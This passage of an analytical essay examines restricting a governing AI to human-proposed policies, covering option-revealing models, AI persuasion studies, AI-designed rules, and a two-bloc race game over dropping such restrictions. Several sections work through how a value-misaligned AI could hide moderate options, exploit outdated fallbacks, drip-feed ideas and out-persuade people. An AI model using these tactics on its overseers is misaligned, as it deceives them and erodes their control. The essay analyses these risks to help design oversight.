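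| The proposal comes too late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for familiar problems |
| Officials screen the proposal out | No | Yes, if they let the broad entry through | Only if nobody screens the predictions | Only if nobody screens the answers |
| The policy fits only roughly | Partly | Yes | Often | Often, for familiar problems |

Catch-all instructions fill the most gaps because they remove the most protection that comes from limiting the AI to human proposals. Predicting proposals is most useful when people would propose a policy but haven't done so yet. An accurate predictor reproduces people's blind spots along with their ideas, so if everybody who writes about copied workers is thinking of wages, most of the predicted proposals will concern wages too. Developers could ask the predictor what people would propose after ten years of careful thought, but it would have no records of such proposals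 to learn from, so its answers would be guesses.

Predicted proposals also make it easy to let the menu grow too long, because a model could write 300,000 policies overnight, a task that might take people years. By the earlier calculation, a menu of that length could carry a 95% risk of catastrophe. A state that used predicted proposals would need to limit their number or have the AI draw at random from the better ones.

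A conditional pause and a predictor that asks for help could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the electoral roll suddenly grew, the pause would keep the new voters from deciding anything while the predictor asked people what they wanted to do. Their answers would arrive before the election instead of after it, but someone would still have to think of the shared vote.

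## Letting the AI suggest options people have missed

A predictor trained on people's past proposals misses the same kinds of options they do. A governing AI might notice some of these options, so a state could let it tell people about them and leave people to decide which to add to the menu. In the society with copyable workers, the AI might explain a shared vote, and a citizen or a parliament could then propose it.

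People would still write the menu, but it could now include a dangerous policy that no human had thought of, provided it looked acceptable to someone. Suppose that one human proposal in 100,000 is catastrophic, so that a menu of 1,000 carries a risk of up to 1%. If one AI suggestion in 100 is catastrophic and people fail to recognise a tenth of those, about one adopted suggestion in 1,000 will be catastrophic. Twenty adopted suggestions would then carry a risk of up to 2%, twice that of the human menu. If people missed only one bad suggestion in a thousand, the twenty would add about 0.02%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how well people judge the AI's suggestions, though it also matters which options the AI chooses not to show them.

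### Why an AI might hide the moderate options

Economists have studied experts who know of more options than the person in charge. Auster and Pavoni consider a procurement manager who knows of products that senior managers have never heard of. The procurement manager can tell the senior managers about some of these products before they write the list of permitted purchases.

The surveillance example shows what can go wrong. The AI's ideal level of surveillance equals the threat level, which lies between 0 and 1, and people's ideal level is lower by *b* = 0.1. Suppose people have thought only of mild measures, such as extra patrols and cameras in stations. The AI decides which other measures to reveal before it learns how serious the threat is.

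If the AI reveals every measure, people will set the cap at 0.8. It does better by hiding those between about 0.717 and 0.883. For example, it might mention cameras that record every street all day but not street cameras that record only after an alarm. People would like to stop at 0.8, but they know of no measure there. They can stop at 0.717, which is too weak for the worst threats, or also allow 0.883, which is stronger than they would like. Both are equally far from 0.8, and people lose the same amount on average either way. Auster and Pavoni assume that people then choose what the agent, here the AI, prefers. The AI could also break the tie by revealing a measure very slightly milder than 0.883. People therefore permit a measure they would have forbidden if they had known about the one at 0.8.

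Hiding options hurts the AI when the threat is 0.75, because it must settle for 0.717. But its loss is the square of the error, so a small miss hardly matters, while the stronger measure helps it a lot when the threat is close to 1. The best range for the AI to hide extends 2(√2 − 1)*b*, or about 0.83*b*, on either side of the cap, which reduces its average loss from about 0.0027 to 0.0009. If it hid a wider range, it would lose too much flexibility.

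For people, Auster and Pavoni's formula gives an average loss of

*b*² − (8/3)(3 − 2√2)*b*³,

which is about 0.0095 when *b* is 0.1. The loss was 0.0087 with the cap and no hiding, and it would be 0.0100 if the AI could do whatever it liked. Hiding a few moderate options therefore undoes about two thirds of the benefit of the cap.

Some evidence suggests that human experts behave like this. In separate work, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance said their advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived these products as more extreme.

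Ordinary human proposals can limit the damage. If somebody has proposed a measure at exactly 0.8, people will stop there whatever the AI says, so it has no reason to hide anything. A proposal at 0.76 is nearly as good, because the AI can then hide only the range from 0.76 to 0.84, and people's loss falls to about 0.0088. A state therefore has a reason to collect moderate proposals even if the AI never selects them.

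People can also set a limit without naming each measure, such as allowing up to 100 hours of recording per street per month. Auster and Pavoni note that someone who can describe all the possible actions, but is unsure which are available, would permit an unbroken range of them. The AI might still influence where the range ended. This defence works better for hours and taxes than for ideas like the shared vote, which people can hardly permit before they have heard of them.

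### A list of permissions gives the AI a reason to speak

If people listed only what the AI must not do, it could use any measure they had never thought of, and telling them about one would only give them a chance to forbid it. Auster and Pavoni conclude that an agent facing a list of prohibitions has no reason to reveal anything. Under the menu restriction, the AI has to reveal an option before it can use it, which gives it a reason to tell people what they have missed. This is an advantage over a rule that allows anything not forbidden.

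The AI would still reveal only what helped it. In Francetich and Schipper's model of procurement, a supplier whose costs are higher than the buyer imagined tells her, because otherwise her contracts are useless to him. If costs could be lower than she imagined, no supplier tells her. A governing AI that wanted larger budgets might likewise warn people about unexpected expenses but not about unexpected savings.

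Being suspicious of silence usually gives people some protection. If a used-car dealer says nothing about the brakes, a sensible buyer assumes they are bad. But this works only because the buyer knows that cars have brakes. Francetich and Schipper report from earlier work that someone unaware of a whole aspect of the problem can't infer anything from nobody mentioning it.

### Suggestions made after the problem appears

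In the surveillance example, people fixed the list before the AI knew how serious the threat was. They could instead let the AI suggest further measures once it knows, and keep the right to refuse them. Auster and Pavoni call this renegotiation.

Suppose the threat turns out to be 0.85. The AI would use the permitted measure at 0.883, but it would rather have 0.85, so it tells people about a measure of that strength. People want only 0.75, and 0.85 is closer to that than 0.883, so both sides gain if people add it to the permitted measures.

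This agreement is possible partly because people don't fully understand what the AI is doing. If they knew every option, they would realise that the AI suggests 0.8 exactly when the threat is 0.8, and would hold out for 0.7. But they have only just heard of this one measure and can't imagine the others it might have suggested. So they conclude only that the AI prefers 0.8 to both 0.717 and 0.883, which puts the threat between about 0.76 and 0.84. Given that range, they do better by accepting 0.8 than by letting the AI choose from the old list.

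They will sometimes be wrong to accept. If the threat is 0.73, people want 0.63, and they would be slightly better off with 0.717 than with the suggested 0.73. On average, though, they gain:

| What people know and allow, with *b* at 0.1 | People's average loss |
|---|---|
| They know every option and set the best cap | 0.0087 |
| The AI hides the middle options and may suggest them later | 0.0092 |
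| The AI hides the middle options for good | 0.0095 |
| The AI may do anything | 0.0100 |

However, an AI that expects to be able to suggest options later has a reason to hide more at the start. Suppose the strictest surveillance people can imagine is 0.6. The AI could at first reveal only the measures at 1 and above. People would permit the measure at 1, which is as far above their ideal cap as 0.6 is below it. Later the AI could suggest any measure it wanted between 0.6 and 1, and people would accept each time. It would end up with full discretion, as if there were no cap.

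In this example, allowing later suggestions helps people only if they already know of an option within about 0.12 of the best cap. People who know much less than this do better if they require the AI to make all its suggestions in advance, though that may be impossible when the problem is new.

### The price of an expert's honesty

The AI benefits from hiding options because people would use what they learn to restrict its choices. If it told them about the measure at 0.8, they would withdraw permission for the one at 0.883. Piermont asks how a decision-maker could remove this motive.

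His example is the investor who has not realised that exchange rates can change. The investor has a broker who does know this, and who earns a different commission on each of three assets:

| Asset | Investor's payoff if the rate is favourable | Investor's payoff if it is unfavourable | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both rates are equally likely. If the broker says nothing, the investor always holds B, which is worth 3 to him and 2 to the broker. If the broker explains exchange rates, the investor chooses A when the rate is favourable and B when it is not. That is worth 5 to him but only (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 to the broker, who therefore stays silent.

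Both would prefer a contract for C when the rate is favourable and B when it is not, which gives the investor (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 and the broker (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. But once the investor understands exchange rates, he can do even better by choosing A and B. In Piermont's solution, the investor commits to B at the start and gives the broker a veto over any change. The broker can then explain exchange rates without losing anything. The investor chooses the best contract for himself that leaves the broker with at least 2, which is the one that gives him 4 and the broker 3.

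The investor gets 1 less than he would have with full knowledge, and he may also have to wait. Suppose he has not heard of B either, so he starts with A, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker explained everything at once, the investor would get 5 and the broker 1. But the broker can first mention only B, which gives them 3 and 2, and explain exchange rates in the next round, which gives them 4 and 3. An expert with a veto therefore gains by releasing ideas slowly. An AI that did this with policies would delay improvements that a fast-changing society needs quickly.

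Piermont proves that any scheme that guarantees full disclosure is equivalent to a series of offers the expert can veto. He adds that a politician drafting a law could hardly commit credibly to letting a scientific adviser veto the changes. If the politician can't make that commitment, no scheme can guarantee that the adviser reveals everything.

A parliament that promised a governing AI a veto over replacing policies could break the promise by passing another law. If it kept the promise, it would protect the error in the AI's values, because a policy that served the AI's aims could stay in force until the AI agreed to replace it.

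Under the menu restriction, people could make a milder promise that for a year they won't remove an entry merely because the AI has told them of a better one. The AI could then reveal moderate options without immediately losing the extreme ones. But people sometimes need to remove an entry because of what they have learned. If the AI told them that companies would soon be able to copy workers, they would want to immediately withdraw the proposal to give the vote to anyone who has worked in the country for a year. Piermont's model leaves out such discoveries because it assumes that new possibilities don't change the value of the contracts people already understood.

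### The power to choose what people vote on

Even if people know exactly what they want, an adviser who controls the proposals can lead them to accept something far from it. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described an official who alone can propose a budget to voters. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget applies.

Suppose voters want to spend $50 million on schools and the fallback is $20 million. They will accept anything up to $80 million, because it is no further from what they want than the fallback is. An official who wants to spend as much as possible therefore proposes $80 million. In general, the most the official can get is

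2 × what voters want − fallback.

If the fallback were $50 million, the official could not raise spending at all. If it were zero, the official could get $100 million.

This makes AI suggestions riskier in a fast-changing world. As existing law becomes outdated, the fallback gets worse, and people will accept more extreme suggestions to escape it. When copies are about to decide an election and the menu contains nothing on the subject, people may agree to almost any remedy the AI offers. An AI with a value error therefore has the most bargaining power when there is a coverage gap.

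The official's power depends on nobody else being able to propose $50 million. If everybody can add to the menu, the official loses that power as long as somebody thinks of the moderate option. A state could also ask several AI systems with different aims for suggestions. A system that aimed to reduce surveillance would have reason to suggest cameras that record only after an alarm.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise companies. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems in schools, hospitals and welfare agencies help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for example by turning need into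 a predicted cost.

Park's experiments also suggest that an AI can leave options out without deliberately hiding them. He gave 20 two-way decisions to versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, and added circumstances that could justify changing the recommendation. Llama was much less able to change its answer after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. If several companies train their models to avoid similar recommendations, a government that asks all of the models may learn less than it hopes.

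### Policies that AI has already designed

AI systems have invented rules that people preferred to rules written by humans, at least in small games. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play an investment game for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the others each received between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

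The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in a last set of rounds:

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everybody gets an equal share | 66.2% |
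| Each player gets back what they put in, plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Players are paid according to the fraction of their coins they put in | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI trained on players who only maximise their own winnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule was similar to the third rival, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It combined a left-wing concern for people who start with less with a right-wing intolerance of free riders. When starting wealth was most unequal, players showed no reliable preference between the AI's rule and the third rival.

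A later experiment was closer to managing a fishery. In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, a rule gave four players resources from a shared pool, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. When the rule gave everyone equal amounts, people stopped returning anything and the pool usually ran out. When it rewarded players in proportion to what they had returned, some became too poor to recover, and no game reached round 40 with all four players still active. Under the AI's rule, 65% of games reached round 40, and 55% of those still had all four players. The players' total gain was about 150% higher than under the best simple rule.

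The AI had learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to briefly exclude people who returned too little. The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly and that they could explain. Players preferred the simpler rule. This is an encouraging model for the menu. The AI finds an unfamiliar idea, people work out why it succeeds, and then they write their own entry using only what they understand.

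These results don't show that an AI could design a tax system. In 2022 Koster and colleagues denied that their work supported "AI government". In *Deep Mechanism Design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe an AI that designed taxes for a simulated economy. It set marginal tax rates above 50% for everyone, and up to 80% for people with lower incomes. The simulated workers apparently didn't behave enough like real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that designers need a good model of how people behave under a new rule, but can only learn this by observing people under that rule. The problem would be worst in a society that had just changed.

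The Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind, drafts statements that might express a group's common ground. Each member first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, one language model then writes perhaps 32 candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members can criticise it, and the system can then revise it.

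*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that its 5,734 participants generally preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the share as more than 56%. The AI took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed, and groups were less divided afterwards. Once members had written their criticisms, the AI also gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

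This could fill a gap when the pieces of a policy are scattered among many people. One person might suggest that copies should have some say, and another that copying must not multiply anybody's power. A mediator could combine these into something like the shared vote. But because it starts from opinions that people have already expressed, it is unlikely to reveal a problem that nobody has noticed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection from the critic Volpe, who thinks a system that aims for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, had in mind.

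### Judging an idea one could not have had

People can often recognise a good answer that they would never have found. A chess player may see that a move wins once a stronger player points it out, and the players in the investment game could tell which rule they preferred without being able to design it. But they had played under both rules for ten rounds and seen how each affected their winnings. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that the players might have voted differently if somebody had only described the rules to them.

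A state could give people the same advantage by trying a suggestion on a small scale. For example, a town could have copies share votes in its council election before the country adopted the rule. A trial is useful only when its effects appear quickly, stay local and can be undone. People would still have to rely on the AI's description when a policy concerned engineered viruses or a new weapon.

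If an AI could suggest options, people would be listening to a very persuasive speaker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the studies of opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or human persuader. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, by 8.3.

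The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and then reached 9.7 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

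People could hardly tell when the claims were false, which is more worrying for anyone who has to vet suggestions. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The AI's advantage was also greater among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), which matters here because nobody knows much about an option that has only just been revealed.

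The effect extended to donations in the last study, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments probably overstate the danger in some respects. Participants were paid to talk with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. An AI that only listed options might influence people much less, although one with a value error would have a reason to do more than list them. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people the researchers could question again.

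A state could use these findings to protect itself by limiting the length and speed of the AI's explanations, having people check each claim, and waiting several months before anyone votes. But waiting does more harm when the world is changing fast. If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, a ten-month delay would bring more than eight years' worth of change at today's pace. Limiting length has a drawback too, because a very unfamiliar policy may need a long explanation.

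### If the AI has nothing to hide

Most of these problems arise when the AI's goals differ from people's. An AI with no value error would have no reason to hide the moderate options, since the policy people chose after learning about them would suit its goals too. It wouldn't demand a veto or exploit a bad fallback. If people misunderstood a suggestion, it would have reason to correct them even if this made them reject it.

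An AI that is nearly aligned would also do little harm by hiding options. In Auster and Pavoni's example, the range of options it hides is proportional to *b*, and the extra loss to people is proportional to the cube of *b*. If *b* were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the AI would hide a range only 0.03 wide, and the harm would be 1/125 as large. This result requires the AI's aims to be off by the same small amount in every situation, so it doesn't hold for an AI that is nearly right about ordinary policies but badly wrong about strange ones.

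People would still have trouble telling a well-meaning AI from a selective one. Both might suggest exactly the same options, even though the selective one had left some out. Checking those suggestions wouldn't reveal the missing options if people had never thought of them.

Even an AI that people rightly trusted would have to leave out most policies. It might know of 10,000 policies on copied workers when a parliament might have time to discuss only twenty, and its choice of those twenty would largely settle the outcome. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators can already combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Tessler and colleagues mention a reform of how American hospitals allocate kidneys, in which patients, doctors and advocates were widely consulted. People praised the result, but the reform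 took 20 years. An AI could have drafted the new formula in a moment, but the people consulted would still have needed time to argue about it.

The AI's description of an option could also affect whether people accept it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so nobody can simply observe those preferences. An AI could truthfully say that the shared vote "keeps anyone from buying an election" or that it "gives each copy half the voice of a human". If people would accept the policy after hearing one description and reject it after hearing the other, an AI trying only to follow their preferences has no obvious way to find out what they are. It could give both descriptions, but it would still have to put one first, and the order could also affect their answer.

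Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think at roughly the same level. They also assume that citizens can follow the reasons for a law and tell when someone is using power over them arbitrarily. If an AI is far more intelligent than its citizens, they may be unable to do either, however kind it is. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of the resulting problems, such as keeping the AI's authority within limits, but that citizens' inability to follow its reasons or recognize arbitrary power calls for new theory.

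Letting people decide which suggestions to adopt answers part of this objection, since they can refuse anything they don't understand. But the best remedy for a new problem may be one that nobody can understand. People would then have to choose between leaving the policy gap unfilled and adopting a policy because the AI recommends it. A parliament that regularly adopted policies for that reason would be approving the AI's own laws, even though a person formally proposed each one.

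## Competition and the pressure to drop the restriction

A parliament that leaves a policy gap unfilled can't make other countries do the same. Suppose two blocs of countries, North and South, each have a governing AI that may choose only among human proposals. Companies in both blocs learn to copy workers, and neither bloc's menu of proposals contains a suitable policy. North then lets its AI act outside the menu. Within days the AI introduces shared votes, copying permits and a new tax, while South waits for somebody to think of them. Companies prefer to copy workers where the law is settled, so many move to North, where their taxes pay for more computing power and weapons.

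North's advantage depends on the size of the gap. When the gap is small, human proposals handle nearly every situation well, and an AI that can invent its own policies will seldom find anything much better. As the world changes and human proposals fall behind, the harm from missing policies grows faster than the gap, and so does the benefit of dropping the restriction.

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's project ideas, expects strong incentives to give AI systems the political tasks they do better than people, such as drafting proposals, negotiating and persuading. According to Mills, Amodei applied similar reasoning to war in February, arguing that democracies might one day need weapons that operate without human control if their enemies used them first.

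### A game between two blocs

A simple game, original to this discussion, shows when such pressure becomes a race. A bloc that drops the restriction gains *A* from better and faster policies. Its unrestricted AI also imposes a risk *R* on both blocs, since a war or an engineered virus would not stop at the border. A bloc that keeps the restriction while the other drops it loses a further *S* by falling behind. The results are:

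- If both keep the restriction, each gets 0.
- If only one drops it, that bloc gets *A* − *R* and the other gets −*R* − *S*.
- If both drop it, each gets *A* − 2*R*.

For example, *R* is 3 if an unrestricted AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each bloc 100. Two such AIs have a 5.9% chance of causing at least one, so adding the risks is nearly exact. With *R* at 3, a bloc faces these choices:

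| Size of the gap | Keep, if the other keeps | Drop, if the other keeps | Keep, if the other drops | Drop, if the other drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (*A* = 1, *S* = 1) | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| Medium (*A* = 2, *S* = 2) | 0 | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| Large (*A* = 4, *S* = 2) | 0 | 1 | −5 | −2 |

When the gap is small, each bloc does best to keep the restriction whatever the other does. When it is medium, each does best to copy the other. Both might keep the restriction for decades, but if one dropped it, the other would follow. When the gap is large, the blocs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best to drop the restriction whatever the other does, so both end up with −2, although they would have had 0 if both had kept it.

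In general, a bloc will drop the restriction first if *A* is greater than *R*, and will follow the other if *A* + *S* is greater than *R*. If *A* is greater than 2*R*, both blocs gain when both drop it, so they have no reason to prevent a race.

Suppose that *A* and *S* both start at zero and rise by 0.5 a year as the menu becomes outdated. Each bloc would start to copy the other after three years, and both would drop the restriction after six. Dropping it would leave them worse off until year twelve. If *A* and *S* rose ten times faster, the blocs would start copying each other after less than four months and drop the restriction after about seven.

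Suspicion can start the race earlier. If a bloc thinks there is a probability *q* that the other has secretly dropped the restriction, it does better to drop its own when

*q* > (*R* − *A*) / *S*.

With a medium gap, it has to think secret cheating more likely than not. If *A* rises to 2.5, a 25% chance is enough.

A bloc might also start a race by mistake, because it acts on its own estimate of *R*. If North's engineers are too confident in their AI and estimate *R* at 1 when it is really 3, North will drop the restriction while the gap is still medium, and South will follow even if it knows the true value. If each government independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 19% with two governments and 65% with ten.

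### A promise to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

The closest evidence on whether a menu restriction would survive such pressure comes from AI companies that promised to restrict themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training a model if it reached a certain level before the company could be sure it was safe.

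Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new, more flexible approach as an alternative to tying the company "to the mast". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

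Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up an unconditional promise because of what its rivals might do, much like a bloc with a high *q*.

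Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a model that can do the work of its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong case that its own risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. This second promise is close to the copying strategy in the game.

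The revision also added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must acknowledge when those risks are significant, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to continue depends heavily on that comparison, both the board and a separate trust must approve the report. Besides competition, Anthropic said it made the revision because fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

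This is a single case, and a company can change a voluntary policy much more easily than a state can change its constitution. A menu restriction that only a two-thirds majority could repeal might survive a period of alarm about a rival, but the argument that persuaded Anthropic would apply equally to a state. Companies can also ask a government to make everybody slow down, while states have no higher authority to ask. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives making such a request.

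Governments can push companies to drop restrictions. In February 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rivals stepped in, according to Dispatches' essay *AI and Its Discontents*. A Fortune (2026) article on the dispute cited a long-standing warning that if a few companies build powerful AI in close cooperation with governments, its safety will depend on the rivalries of the people in charge. A government that punishes a supplier for keeping such limits might also put few limits on its own AI.

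### How people relax control as they gain experience

People may also relax a restriction gradually, even without competition. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise the company's coding agent, which can ask permission before each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched for mistakes.

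According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September, which speeds up work on the next model.

Programmers can safely supervise an agent this way because they can test code and restore an earlier version. A government could also test and reverse a change to parking charges, but not a law that lets a company win an election. The figures are therefore better evidence of how a government might treat an AI that has made routine decisions well for years than of whether it would give up control of its constitution. But if officials got used to trusting the AI on parking, they might also check its choices less carefully when the stakes were higher.

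### What AI leaders expect one another to do

Hardly any AI executive publicly favours government by AI. In the dispute of November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Amodei also opposes handing over governance, but Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took Amodei's side.

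Some critics don't believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that this support is a reasonable inference from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if an AI would make better decisions.

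These people's expectations may matter more than their preferences. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who doesn't prefer rule by AI but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

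In the game with a medium gap, such expectations could cause the race people fear. Neither bloc wants to drop the restriction first, but either will if it thinks the other probably has. If experts tell officials in both capitals that a handover is inevitable, each bloc may decide that waiting is pointless. Officials may also have little time to think. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects much AI policy to be made during overlapping emergencies like the recent discovery of serious flaws in the internet's core software.

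Public opinion may push governments to keep the restriction. Williams describes a handover as extremely unpopular, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of one is feeding a backlash. Suppose voters punish a government that drops the restriction, which lowers its payoff by 2. With a large gap, dropping the restriction first would then give it −1 instead of 1, so it would wait. If the other bloc dropped the restriction, it would still follow, because following gives −4 and keeping the restriction alone gives −5. Angry voters can therefore turn a race back into a game of copying, but only in countries where voters can remove the government.

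### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its AI models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). That month, the trade publication THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

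The last requirement resembles the menu restriction. An AI that can finish a job only by breaking a rule has to leave the job unfinished, just as a governing AI has to choose the least bad policy or none when no human proposal is adequate.

Microsoft published the code in a very competitive industry, which is some evidence that competition doesn't always push companies to loosen their limits. But the draft has put the company at little disadvantage so far, because Microsoft had not yet trained any models on it. A better test will come if customers leave because a rival's AI finishes tasks that Microsoft's AI refuses. Suleyman wants the AI companies to coordinate, so he probably doesn't think one company's code is enough. For governments, the code shows that an organisation can write down such a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the organisation will keep to it under pressure.

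### Agreements that both sides can check

The two blocs could agree to keep the restriction and punish any breach. With a large gap, a bloc gains 1 by dropping the restriction while the other keeps it, so an expected penalty above 1 would deter it. If inspectors caught only one breach in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5. A bloc that is certain the other is cheating gains 3 by doing the same, so at that detection rate the penalty would have to exceed 15. Better inspection would reduce suspicion and allow milder penalties.

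Inspectors could check part of the menu restriction quite easily. People would file each proposal in a sealed international register before the AI chose, and inspectors would then confirm that every policy the AI adopted matched an earlier entry. They would have more trouble with proposals that an AI had written and a person had only signed, or with an entry as broad as "do what best protects citizens". The agreement would have to limit these too, or each bloc could drop the restriction in practice and still pass every inspection.

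Other agreements would limit AI development itself. One norm on Forethought's list is that no country should start an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) unless another has already started one or a majority of nations agrees. This norm is another use of the copying strategy. It would work if the gap were medium, but it would need a penalty if the gap were large.

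Forethought describes verification as a big open problem. It suggests designing chips so that inspectors can tell which ones could train AI, and having rivals such as the United States and China monitor each other closely enough to rule out secret research. Spies have detected large operations before, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but it would be much easier to hide a few lines of software that let a governing AI choose options that humans hadn't proposed.

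Companies may struggle to agree even on what to measure. Anthropic has revised its definition of dramatically faster AI progress twice since February and admits it has "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, which would help inspectors whatever limits the parties chose.

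Two blocs that expect to deal with each other for many years may not need formal penalties. If one breaks the agreement and the other responds by dropping its own restriction for good, the bloc that cheated gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. This deters cheating only if a year's head start isn't enough to win permanently. If technology changed ten times faster, a year's head start would equal a decade of progress at today's rate, and the threat of that response might no longer deter cheating.

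### A leader that can afford to wait

A bloc far ahead of its rivals could keep the restriction without an agreement. It would lose little by letting them catch up somewhat, so its *S* would be close to zero. With *A* at 2 and *R* at 3, it would keep the restriction even if everyone else dropped theirs. But if *A* rose to 4, it would drop the restriction, because a large lead doesn't make the unrestricted AI's policies any less tempting.

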